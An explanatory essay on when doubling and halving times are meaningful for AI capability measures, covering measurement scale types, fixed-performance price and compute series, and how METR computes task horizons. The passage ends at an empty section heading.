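# When doubling times are meaningful for AI capability measures without physical units

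## What a doubling claim requires of a scale

The doubling time of a quantity is the time it takes to grow by a factor of two. Demographers report doubling times for populations and epidemiologists for case counts, and researchers have recently begun to report them for the abilities of AI models. METR, a research organisation that tests how much work AI models can do on their own, reports that its "task horizon" doubles every few months. The task horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, instead combines each model's results on many tests into one index number, and estimates that the best models gain about 15 points a year.

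METR's statement is about multiplying and Epoch's is about adding, so they rest on different assumptions. A four-hour horizon is twice a two-hour horizon only if zero minutes is a real zero, rather than one METR chose. A gain of 15 points a year is a steady pace only if a point near the bottom of the index is worth as much as a point near the top, though the index needs no true zero. Measurement theory, which psychologists, mathematicians and philosophers developed over the twentieth century, offers a way to check such assumptions.

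### The formula

Suppose a quantity reads x₁ at time t₁ and x₂ at a later time t₂, and that it grows at a constant rate r in between, so that x₂ = x₁ · e^(r(t₂ − t₁)). Dividing by x₁ and taking natural logarithms gives the growth rate:

r = ln(x₂ / x₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

The quantity doubles after a time T for which e^(rT) = 2. Hence T = ln 2 / r, or

T = (t₂ − t₁) · ln 2 / ln(x₂ / x₁)

If the task horizon rises from 60 to 240 minutes in ten months, it doubles twice, so the doubling time is five months. Any two positive readings give a doubling time in this way if the later one is higher, whether or not the growth between them was exponential. To check whether the doubling time is constant, analysts plot the logarithm of many readings against time and see whether the points fall on a straight line.

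Multiplying every reading by the same constant c does not change T, because the ratio becomes cx₂ / cx₁ and c cancels. Measured in hours, the horizon rises from 1 to 4, and the doubling time is still five months. Adding a nonzero constant k to every reading does change T, because the formula then contains ln((x₂ + k) / (x₁ + k)), which differs from ln(x₂ / x₁).

A doubling time is meaningful only on a scale whose zero is not arbitrary. Suppose a pond warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius in ten days. Its temperature has a doubling time of ten days in Celsius, about 22.5 days in Fahrenheit (50 to 68 degrees), and about 200 days in kelvins (283.15 to 293.15). Of the three scales, only Kelvin starts at absolute zero, so only its figure reflects the physics. If the pond had warmed from −5 to 5 degrees Celsius, its Celsius doubling time would be undefined, because the formula uses the logarithm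 of the ratio of the readings, which would be negative.

The effect of a misplaced zero depends on how large the error is relative to the readings. If a faulty clock adds two minutes to each horizon in the invented case, the readings are 62 and 242 minutes and the doubling time moves from 5 months to 5.1. If it adds an hour, the doubling time moves to about 7.6 months. A doubling claim can therefore hold despite a small doubt about the zero, but not if someone set the zero by convention and could as well have set it anywhere else.

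### Scale types and what they allow

The standard vocabulary for these differences comes from a dispute over whether human sensation can be measured. The British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide the question in 1932, and its members were still divided in 1940. Their test case was the sone scale of loudness, which the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped devise. One member held that a law relating sensation to stimulus was meaningless until someone explained what it meant to add sensations. In reply, Stevens (1946) proposed in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that measurement is any assignment of numerals to things by rule, and that different rules lead to different kinds of scale. He identified the kind of scale by asking which transformations of its numbers would leave them able to serve all the same purposes.

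Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, call this the problem of uniqueness and explain it by how much choice a measuring procedure leaves in assigning numbers. Counting the inhabitants of California leaves no choice. Measuring a person's age leaves the unit open, since age can be given in years or months, but birth fixes the zero. Measuring temperature with an ordinary thermometer leaves both the unit and the zero open. An admissible transformation is a change of numbers that uses only this freedom and so loses nothing the scale is meant to record.

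| Scale | Admissible transformation | What all versions share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any increasing function of x | order | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | ax + b, with a > 0 | ratios of differences | Celsius temperature, calendar dates |
| Log-interval | ax^b, with a and b > 0 | ratios of growth rates | the exponential of any interval-scale number |
| Ratio | ax, with a > 0 | ratios of the numbers themselves | minutes, dollars, kelvins |

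Stevens's 1946 list also includes nominal scales, whose numbers are only labels, but not the log-interval scale, which measurement theorists added later. He put calendar dates on an interval scale and periods of time on a ratio scale. Dates convert from one calendar to another by a formula of the form ax + b, so it makes no sense to call the year 2000 twice the year 1000. Periods have a true zero, so one can be twice as long as another. The doubling-time formula uses dates only through the period t₂ − t₁, so it works with any calendar.

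*Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* quotes the measurement theorist Fred Roberts, who calls a statement meaningful if its truth value stays the same whenever every scale in it undergoes an admissible transformation. He traces the definition to work by Patrick Suppes and Joseph Zinnes around 1960 and finds it already implicit in Stevens. "It is twice as warm today" is good English, but it is not meaningful in this technical sense because it can be true in Celsius and false in Fahrenheit on the same day.

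The table below applies the test to five things that people say about AI progress.

| Claim | Ordinal | Interval | Log-interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is ahead of B | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B reached A's level seven months later | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The second gain was twice as large as the first | no | yes | only for gains expressed as growth factors | yes |
| Progress sped up | no | yes, in points per year | yes, in growth rate | yes, but the two senses can disagree |
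| The quantity doubles every N months | no | no | no | yes |

On an ordinal scale, readings of 10, 20 and 30 have no better standing than their squares, 100, 400 and 900. The two gains are equal in one version and unequal in the other, and so any talk of the size or pace of gains falls away. The time lag survives because it needs only a comparison of levels: one looks up when A reached a level and when B first matched or passed it, and takes the difference on the calendar. (It does need an actual model at that level. Reading a lag off a line drawn between two releases brings back assumptions about distance.)

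Epoch's index is an example of an interval scale. Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, but it could have given them 30 and 50. In either version, a gain of 15 points a year is three quarters of the gap between the two models, which is a meaningful claim about pace if the intervals are sound. But at that rate, GPT-5's score would take ten years to double from 150 and three years and four months to double from 50, even though the model and the trend are the same. An interval scale does permit doubling claims about gains, though not about levels. If a series rises by 5 points in one year, 10 in the next and 20 in the one after, its yearly gain doubles each year wherever the zero is set.

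The "sped up" row is ambiguous even for ratio scales. A quantity that doubles every five months has a constant growth rate, but the amount it gains each month, in minutes or dollars, keeps rising. Someone who says that progress in task horizons accelerated in 2024 usually means that the growth rate rose, which is the stronger claim.

### Why a log-interval scale loses the doubling time

A log-interval scale does not fix a doubling time. Its numbers are positive and adding a constant to them is not an admissible transformation, but raising them all to the same positive power is, and that can change the doubling time. Suppose an invented series reads 10, 20 and 40 at months 0, 4 and 8, and then 80 at month 10. Its doubling time is four months at first and then two. Squaring each reading gives 100, 400, 1,600 and 6,400, with doubling times of two months and then one. Taking square roots gives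 doubling times of eight months and then four.

In all three versions, growth becomes twice as fast after month 8, but there is no reason to prefer one version's doubling time over the others. If x′ = ax^b, then ln x′ = ln a + b ln x, so every growth rate in the series is multiplied by b and every doubling time is divided by b. The ratio of two growth rates within the series is unchanged because b cancels, but b does not cancel in a comparison with another series, which may have its own exponent. Exponential growth remains exponential, because a power of an exponential is an exponential, but the doubling time in months depends on the choice of b.

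### The dispute over Stevens's typology

Stevens also listed the statistics that each type of scale permits. He allowed medians for ordinal data, but means and standard deviations only for interval and ratio data. He conceded that psychologists constantly broke this rule, often with fruitful results. Statisticians have argued about the rule ever since, and *Measured Inference* calls the two camps "statistical libertarians" and "measurement bureaucrats".

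The libertarians' favourite text is a two-page story by Lord (1953), *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*. A retired professor sells shirt numbers to football teams from a vending machine, and the freshmen complain that theirs are too low. The professor consults a statistician, who finds that all the numbers in the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the 1,600 the freshmen bought have a mean of 50.3. Chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one sample in a hundred, so somebody has probably tampered with the machine. The professor objects that nobody can average labels. The statistician replies that the calculation works the same way whatever the numbers stand for.

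Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, give an example from a conference reception where guests received raffle tickets numbered from 1 as they arrived. When ticket 126 won, one guest checked it against her own, using the number as a label. She then remarked that there did not seem to be 126 people in the room, using it as a count with a true zero. One of the two statisticians held ticket 56 and saw that he had arrived too early to win, which uses only the order. They conclude that scale type is not a fixed attribute of data but depends on the question and on what else the analyst knows. They also discuss John Tukey's complaint that a scale with slightly uneven intervals is still nearly an interval scale, and that treating it as ordinal throws away most of what it records.

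Lord's story is weaker evidence against Stevens's rule than it looks. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, point out that the numbers are labels only with respect to the players, whereas the statistician's conclusion is about the machine. The average number measures how far the machine is biased towards low or high numbers, and they argue that it does so on an interval scale. If so, the calculation obeys Stevens's rule. The raffle is harder to explain away, but it counts against the idea that data come with a fixed scale type, which the test of meaningfulness does not need. Velleman and Wilkinson themselves recommend that analysts who have reached a conclusion check whether the data plausibly have the kind of scale it requires.

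This narrower rule is enough for doubling claims. It allows an analyst to fit an exponential curve to Epoch's index and forecast next year's score, and if the forecast is good, it converts without loss to any other version of the index. The rule applies to the claims the analyst then makes. "The index will stand at 170 next autumn" still holds after a change of zero, once the number is converted, but "AI capability doubles every ten years" does not. In *On Measurement Scales*, Larroulet Philippi raises a different objection, that the line between ordinal and interval scales is too coarse to describe what researchers believe about their measures. That seems right, since one can be confident that one gap is larger than another without knowing by how much. But this partial knowledge gives little help with doubling claims, because it does not supply a zero.

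### Odds, log-odds and the logistic curve

Most AI benchmarks report the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Velleman and Wilkinson cite such fractions as data that do not fit Stevens's scheme, because they have a ceiling as well as a floor. A score can double from 10% to 20%, but a score above 50% cannot double. Researchers usually remove the ceiling by converting the probability of success p into odds, p / (1 − p), which start at zero and have no upper limit. The natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, has no limit in either direction.

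| Probability of success | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 26.9% | 0.37 | −1 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 73.1% | 2.72 | 1 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

The logistic curve goes the other way, from log-odds back to a probability:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The plot of probability against log-odds is a flattened S. As log-odds rise from 0 to 4 in steps of one, the probability goes from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Equal steps in log-odds therefore raise the score by less and less as it approaches the ceiling.

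The growth rate depends on which quantity one follows. Suppose a model's score rises from 90% to 95% in six months. The score has grown by about 6%, a pace that would double it in over six years if there were no ceiling. The odds of success have risen from 9 to 19 and double in about five and a half months. The error rate has fallen from 10% to 5%, so it halves every six months. All three calculations are correct, and all three quantities have a true zero. Anyone who reports one of these rates as the speed of AI progress is making a choice that the mathematics does not determine.

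Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that builds and analyses tests, uses the logistic curve to separate a person's ability from a question's difficulty. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) applies the simplest version, the Rasch model, to AI benchmarks. In this model, test-taker i answers question j correctly with probability σ(θᵢ − βⱼ), where θ is ability and β is difficulty. Adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so θ has no natural zero, but e^θ does. If the model fits, a doubling of e^θ has a definite meaning because it doubles the odds of success on every question.

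Questions also differ in how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones, so the more general item response model gives each question a slope. In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2026) write the probability of success on question i as σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ). Doubling every ability and halving every slope leaves every prediction unchanged. The unit of θ is therefore arbitrary, as its zero already was, and e^θ is on a log-interval scale instead of a ratio scale. As a result, the model no longer gives a meaningful doubling time unless something outside it fixes the unit.

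### From score to capability

Besides a scale with a true zero, a doubling claim about AI capability requires inferring what the test measures from the recorded score, and then inferring the capability people care about from what the test measures. Lizka Vaintrob and Gregory Lewis emphasized this distinction in 2026 posts on the "y-axis problem" in charts of AI progress.

Truong and Koyejo use a mercury thermometer to explain how a score becomes a measurement. The height of the column is only a score, but people accept it as a measurement of temperature because they understand how mercury expands with heat. Nobody has a comparable account of why one AI model scores 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and another scores 84%. The difference could come from knowledge, skill at multiple-choice tests, or the particular selection of questions. Jo and Wilson add that the comparison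 also depends on the choice of statistical model. Two AI models with equal accuracy are equally capable if capability means average accuracy, but an item response model can assign them different abilities because their mistakes fall on questions with different slopes.

Even when a quantity is measured well, doubling it need not double the wider capability it is meant to indicate. Typing speed in words per minute has a true zero, so a typist who goes from 30 to 60 has doubled her speed. Nobody would say she has become twice as good a writer, although faster typing probably helps. Suppose the capability is an increasing function f(m) of the measured quantity m, but the shape of f is unknown. If m is a task horizon that doubles every five months and f is the square, capability doubles every two and a half months. If f is the square root, it doubles every ten months, and if f is the logarithm,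 it rises by the same amount every five months and has no fixed doubling time. All three functions give the same ranking of models and the same lag in months between developers. A ratio scale for m therefore gives at most an ordinal scale for f(m), and less than that where the test tracks the capability only loosely, since a higher score then only makes greater capability likely.

Something outside the test has to narrow down f. Physicists did this for thermometers by connecting expansion with heat. In AI, the nearest equivalent would be a record of what models with given scores go on to accomplish, in a unit that matters for its own sake, such as money earned or hours of labour saved. We can also skip this step and make the claim only about the measured quantity. For example, "The price of getting this fixed set of answers halves every year" is a claim about dollars. The test is needed only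 to judge that the answers are as good this year as last, and an ordinal scale is enough for that.

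## Cost and efficiency series: measuring at a fixed level of performance

Researchers get halving times from benchmarks whose scores could not yield them by fixing a level of performance and tracking the money, computing power or time it takes to reach it. Similarly, a company that needs an AI model to pass a certain exam can choose one without a unit of intelligence, because it only has to know which models pass and what the cheapest of them costs.

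### Why order is enough

The analyst picks a benchmark and a score on it, L. At each date t, she lists the models on sale that score L or more and records the lowest price among them:

P(t) = min { price of m : m is on sale at t and score(m) ≥ L }

This formula uses scores only to check whether score(m) ≥ L. Replacing every score, including L, with its square, its log-odds or any other increasing function g does not change which models qualify, because g(score(m)) ≥ g(L) exactly when score(m) ≥ L, so P(t) remains the same number of dollars. Performance therefore needs only an ordinal scale, while price is measured on a ratio scale.

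METR (2026) gives a more general version, which helps with models that score higher when the user pays for more computation. Let s(x) be the score that a system reaches at an expenditure of x. The inverse, s⁻¹(L), is the expenditure that it needs to reach L. After relabelling, the curve becomes g(s(x)) and the target g(L), and the same x still solves the equation. METR usually counts x in money but allows time or tokens as well. (Tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write, and developers charge by the million.)

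### A worked example

Epoch AI applied the method to six benchmarks, using data up to February 2025. One is GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which the first version of GPT-4 scores 33%. Each row below shows a model that reached that score at a lower price than any before it. The price is a weighted average of the input and output token prices, in a 3:1 ratio.

| Model | Release | GPQA Diamond score | Price per million tokens |
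|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 33% | $37.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 50% | $15.00 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 36% | $6.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 33% | $0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | 39% | $0.13 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | 53% | $0.12 |

The price fell by a factor of about 312 in 21 months, which gives a halving time of 21 · ln 2 / ln 312 ≈ 2.5 months. Epoch AI fits a straight line to the logarithms of all six prices and finds that they fell by a factor of 40 per year, or one halving every 2.3 months. But the decline was uneven. The price fell by a factor of 115 in the six months to May 2024 and by only 8% in the next seven months.

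The method still depends on correctly identifying which models reach the threshold. Claude 3 Haiku scores exactly at the threshold, and the standard error of Epoch's GPQA scores is about three percentage points. Had Haiku scored 32%, the price would have stayed at $6 for another six weeks, until the release of Mistral's 8x22 model at $1.20, and the end of the series would be the same. Training on test questions distorts the series more. If developers tuned later models to the benchmark, a cheap model that scores 33% may be worse in ordinary use than the GPT-4 of 2023, and the series would overstate the fall in price.

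### One halving time per level

Prices measured this way need not fall equally fast at every level of performance. The next table uses the first and last prices that Epoch lists for five levels.

| Level | First price | Last price | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 on MMLU (43.9%) | $60.00, November 2021 | $0.07, October 2024 | 3.5 months |
| GPT-4 on MMLU (86%) | $37.50, March 2023 | $0.18, February 2025 | 3.0 months |
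| GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond (33%) | $37.50, March 2023 | $0.12, December 2024 | 2.5 months |
| GPT-4 Turbo on GPQA Diamond (50%) | $15.00, November 2023 | $0.12, December 2024 | 1.9 months |
| GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond (53%) | $7.50, May 2024 | $0.12, December 2024 | 1.2 months |

Across all its benchmarks and levels, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year (halving times of 3.8 and 1.2 months), with a median of 50 (2.1 months). Some of the spread arises because the levels cover different periods, with only recent data for the higher ones. When Epoch dropped all data from before January 2024, the median rose to a factor of 200 a year, even though many of the levels were old ones.

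Even within a single period, prices fall at different rates at different performance levels. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) sorts models into bands by GPQA Diamond score and tracks the price of the cheapest model in each band from April 2024 to November 2025. In the highest band, the price fell by a factor of 31 per year, halving every 2.4 months. In the lowest band, it fell by a factor of 1.7 per year and took almost 16 months to halve.

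Averaging the rates at different performance levels into one rate for "the price of intelligence" requires choosing which levels to include and how much weight to give each, and the order of the levels alone doesn't determine either choice. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a capability number for each model from its benchmark scores, then fits a hedonic price index, the kind statisticians use for computers. This method estimates how much an extra unit of capability adds to the price and subtracts the effect of capability changes from the change in prices. The index therefore depends on the distances between models' capability numbers as well as their order.

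Six of the benchmarks that Zhu uses to link models on a common capability scale show signs that their questions had leaked into training data. Leaving those six out barely changes the ranking of models (the rank correlation is 0.998), but it lengthens the halving time of the quality-adjusted price from about 9 months to about 22 when Zhu treats the capability estimates as exact. Zhu's preferred method, which allows for error in the estimates, gives a smaller shift, from about 16 months to 24, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

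Zhu also calculates the simpler series. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the lowest price per token among models above the January 2025 median capability halved every 18 months. Above the 75th percentile, it halved about every 10 months. Both declines are far slower than any in Epoch's earlier data, though the periods and capability levels differ.

### Tokens, benchmark runs and completed tasks

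Price per token is also an imperfect measure of the cost of a task, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so they can have a lower price per token and still cost more per question. Epoch AI therefore left them out of its per-token series. As a check, Epoch compared six of its trends with the cost of running the whole benchmark. The largest gap was at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level on GPQA Diamond, where the price per token fell by a factor of 400 per year and the cost of running the benchmark fell by a factor of 200.

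Gundlach and colleagues included reasoning models and priced whole benchmark runs, multiplying the tokens each model used by their price at the time. They estimated that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, halving every 3.6 to 5.2 months. The evidence is thinnest for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs, where they had 13 data points and a 90% interval that runs from a slight rise in price to a 32-fold annual fall. Their headline regression adjusts for differences in performance instead of comparing prices strictly at a fixed level. It makes this adjustment using the log-odds of the score, so it assumes that equal steps in log-odds go with equal proportional steps in price. Their results by performance band depend much less on that assumption.

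In the same data, the cost of running the best available models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. This is consistent with falling prices at a fixed level of performance, because the performance of the best available model keeps rising. Redwood Research attributes the rising cost per task to the tasks getting longer and proposes dividing that cost by what a human would be paid for the same task. On the longest tasks they complete half the time, current frontier models cost roughly 3% of what a human would, and that share has not risen as the models improved.

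Average prices can mislead in the other direction. Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that American businesses paid $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents by September. Frontier models' share of usage fell from 53% to 45% between early August and September. Some of the fall in the average price may therefore come from firms moving to weaker models, which would lower the average even if no model became cheaper.

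For many buyers, the most useful measure is the price per completed task, but the evidence on how fast it is falling conflicts. David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI wrote in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, which would halve it every 3.2 months. Zhu describes the work by Emberson and Roodman behind such a figure as extending the fixed-level method to the cost of completing tasks, across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu's own data do not establish any quality-adjusted decline per task, but this is weak evidence against Epoch's figure. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to every earlier month. Zhu's series also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier.

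Even in a well-built price series, prices include profit margins and hardware costs. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the technical part by looking only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep margins low. After dividing out a 30% annual fall in hardware costs, they attributed the remaining gain, about threefold a year, to better algorithms for running models.

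### Computing power needed to match an earlier model

The same method works for training compute. Researchers count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, a quantity with a true zero, and compare it with the number a later model needs to reach the same performance. If an earlier model took 10²⁵ operations and a later one matches it with 10²⁴, the requirement has fallen tenfold, regardless of the scale used to measure performance. The rate at which this requirement falls is the usual measure of algorithmic progress.

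In practice, benchmarks often become too easy within a year or two, so few of them connect old models with new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a joint project of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, avoid the problem by placing 179 models on one capability index, which they fit to scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assume that a model's index score C depends on its training operations F as follows:

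C = k · ln F + b

Here k is the number of index points that a model gains per unit of log computing power, and b stands for the quality of its algorithms. They estimate k at 0.168 on average by comparing models of different sizes that share a training recipe, across three generations of Meta's Llama models. They then use k to calculate b for every model, and find that b rises by 0.297 a year among frontier models, excluding those trained on another model's outputs. To keep C constant while b rises by 0.297, ln F has to fall by 0.297 / 0.168. The computing power needed for a given score therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year, and halves in a little under five months.

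| Step | What it takes from the index |
|---|---|
| Count training operations | nothing |
| Identify models that beat all earlier ones | order |
| Estimate k | intervals |
| Estimate the yearly rise in b | intervals |
| Divide one by the other and exponentiate | intervals, though the zero and the unit cancel out |

The final row shows why the index's arbitrary units don't affect the estimate. If Epoch multiplied every index score by ten, both k and the rise in b would grow tenfold and their ratio would stay the same. Stretching the scale unevenly could change the ratio, because k comes from Llama models and the rise in b from frontier models, which may sit on different parts of the index. If a stretch near the top increased the yearly rise in b from 0.30 to 0.45 without changing k, the ranking of models would stay the same, but the estimate would jump from 6 times a year to nearly 15.

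The estimate is uncertain even if one accepts the index. It is a factor of 5 a year using k from the first Llama generation, 4 using Llama 2, and 20 using Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues put the full range at a factor of 1 to 50 a year, or from no progress to a halving every two months. They are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also note that k may change with the amount of computing power, in which case algorithmic progress, like price, would have a different rate at each level.

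### Time lags

The gap between two groups of models can also be measured in months instead of dollars, since a time lag likewise requires only that performance can be ordered. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 Turbo reached 50% on GPQA Diamond in November 2023, and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched it eight and a half months later, in July 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 56% in June 2024, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 passed it with 57% about six months later. These lags are consistent with the few months to a year that Gundlach and colleagues cite for open-weight models in general. They are also sensitive to small errors in scores close to the one being matched. If Llama had scored one point lower, it would not have matched GPT-4 Turbo, and the lag would have been longer.

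Some published estimates of time lags depend on the size of the differences between index scores as well as their order. Ho and colleagues, for example, note that the ten best models lie within about 0.2 index points of one another while the frontier rises 0.55 points a year. They divide the gap by the rate to conclude that several leading laboratories are probably a few months apart.

### Ten times as efficient is not ten times as capable

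In December 2024, $37.50, once the price of a million GPT-4 tokens, would buy about 312 million tokens from Phi 4. That was enough to answer hundreds of times as many questions, but Phi 4 would still have got nearly half of those in GPQA Diamond wrong. Extra tokens raise the score only if there is some way to use them to improve accuracy, and how much they improve it depends on the shape of the curve s(x).

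Tracking the score at a fixed price does not give a doubling time for capability, because the result is in units of score. Gundlach and colleagues did this for GPQA Diamond, using the log-odds of a correct answer, and found that performance at a constant cost improved about half as fast as performance overall.

The mistake is easiest to make with "effective compute", which combines training operations and algorithmic quality into one number, the operations an older recipe would have needed to reach the same performance. In the notation above, C = k · ln(F · e^(b/k)), so effective compute is F · e^(b/k). If a developer uses four times as many operations and its algorithms become six times as efficient, its effective compute grows 24-fold. Effective compute has a true zero and a meaningful doubling time, but for the newest models it is partly hypothetical, because nobody has trained the old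 recipe at that size and the number is extrapolated from a fitted line.

It also doesn't measure how many times more capable a model is. With k at 0.168, ten times the effective compute adds 0.39 points to the index of Ho and colleagues, roughly the distance from GPT-4 (1.60) to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.97). The tenfold increase means that the old recipe would have needed ten times as much computation to produce the later model.

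## How task horizons in human minutes are calculated

METR measures task horizons in human working time, so they have a true zero, as prices do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method, and METR kept it when it enlarged the set of tasks in January 2026.

### Timing the tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections.

| Collection | Tasks | Human working time |
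|---|---|---|
| Software Atomic Actions | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours |

In one of the shortest tasks, a person takes about three seconds to pick the shell script out of four file names. In one of the longest, a person takes eight hours to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster on a graphics chip.

To get these times, METR paid skilled professionals, whom it calls baseliners, to make timed attempts at the tasks. They averaged about five years of relevant experience and made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Nearly all the attempts at the shortest tasks succeeded, but only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks did. For 21 HCAST tasks, Kwa and colleagues used researchers' estimates instead of measured times.

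A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If three baseliners take 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 70. METR estimates that ordinary averages would make task lengths about 25% longer. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes tasks look shorter than they are, because someone who gives up after ten hours has shown that the task can take more than ten hours. Neither choice affects the doubling time if it changes all task lengths by the same factor, but either could if it changes long tasks by a larger factor than short ones.

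### Fitting the curve

METR tests agents, meaning a model with software that lets it run programs and read the results. In the original study, each agent attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a pass or a fail. Where a task had a graded score, Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at human performance, which for RE-Bench was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

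They then assumed that an agent's probability of success falls with the length of the task along a logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's horizon, β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and the logarithms are natural. When t = h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. The odds of success are (h/t)^β, so doubling the length of a task divides the odds by 2^β.

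Suppose an agent passes 80% of its attempts at 12-minute tasks and 20% at 5-hour tasks. Its log-odds are ln 4 ≈ 1.386 on the short tasks and −1.386 on the long ones. They fall by 2.773 while the logarithm of task length rises by ln(300/12) ≈ 3.219, so β is 2.773/3.219 ≈ 0.86. The log-odds reach zero halfway between the two points on the logarithmic scale, at √(12 × 300) = 60 minutes, so the agent's horizon is one hour. The formula predicts its success rate at any task length, such as 64% at half an hour and 36% at two hours.

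No curve fits real data exactly, so METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. It also divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

This is nearly the item response model from the first section, but its unit is not arbitrary, because Kwa and colleagues measure each task's difficulty by how long it took human baseliners. Raising every h and t to the same power and adjusting β to match would leave the predictions unchanged, but h and t would no longer be in minutes.

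Converting minutes to hours subtracts ln 60 ≈ 4.09 from both log h and log t, so their difference stays the same, as do β and every predicted success rate. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of several models' horizons over time moves down by 4.09 but keeps its slope, so the doubling time does not change.

### The 80% horizon

The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so the log-odds β(log h − log t) must equal ln 4. Solving for t gives

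80% horizon = h · exp(−ln 4/β)

The invented agent's 80% horizon is 60/5 = 12 minutes. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1, a fifth when β is about 0.86, and a sixth when β is about 0.77. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizons.

The 80% horizon is only partly independent evidence, because h and β together determine the whole fitted curve. If an agent improves only on the longest tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and the agent's 80% horizon can fall even though it got no worse at any task. METR does not report a 99% horizon, which it estimates would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, no agent could pass 99% of the tasks, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

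### From horizons to a doubling time

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the best models' horizons, plotted against release date. Its slope gives a doubling time of 207 days for models released from 2019 to early 2025. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times with randomly redrawn task families, tasks and attempts, which gave a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, a difference within the margin of error.

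Over that period the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings in a little over six years. METR is more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon. If the hour-long tasks in the suite are easy for AI, all the models get longer horizons, which shifts the trend line up but doesn't change its slope much.

METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models in January on Time Horizon 1.1, an expanded suite of 228 tasks. The doubling time in days depends on the suite and on which models are used to fit the trend line.

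| Models released since | Original suite | Expanded suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 197 |
| 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

METR had not rerun the models from before 2023, so the 197-day figure uses those models' old horizons. The trend since 2023 became steeper partly because the new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The doubling time therefore depends partly on the choice of tasks, even with the same models and formula.

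In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the fitting. Its software had been subtracting a penalty for steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too flat. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The January doubling times were calculated before the correction, so they are probably a little too short. The effect is small over a long period. In the January data, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released 32 months later, which implies a doubling every 151 days. If Opus 4.5's horizon were 20% lower, the doubling time would be 159 days.

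METR's newest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. It also says that horizons doubled every four months in METR's original plot, but the 2025 paper gave seven months. Four months is close to METR's estimate for models since 2023.

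### Why recent readings are weak

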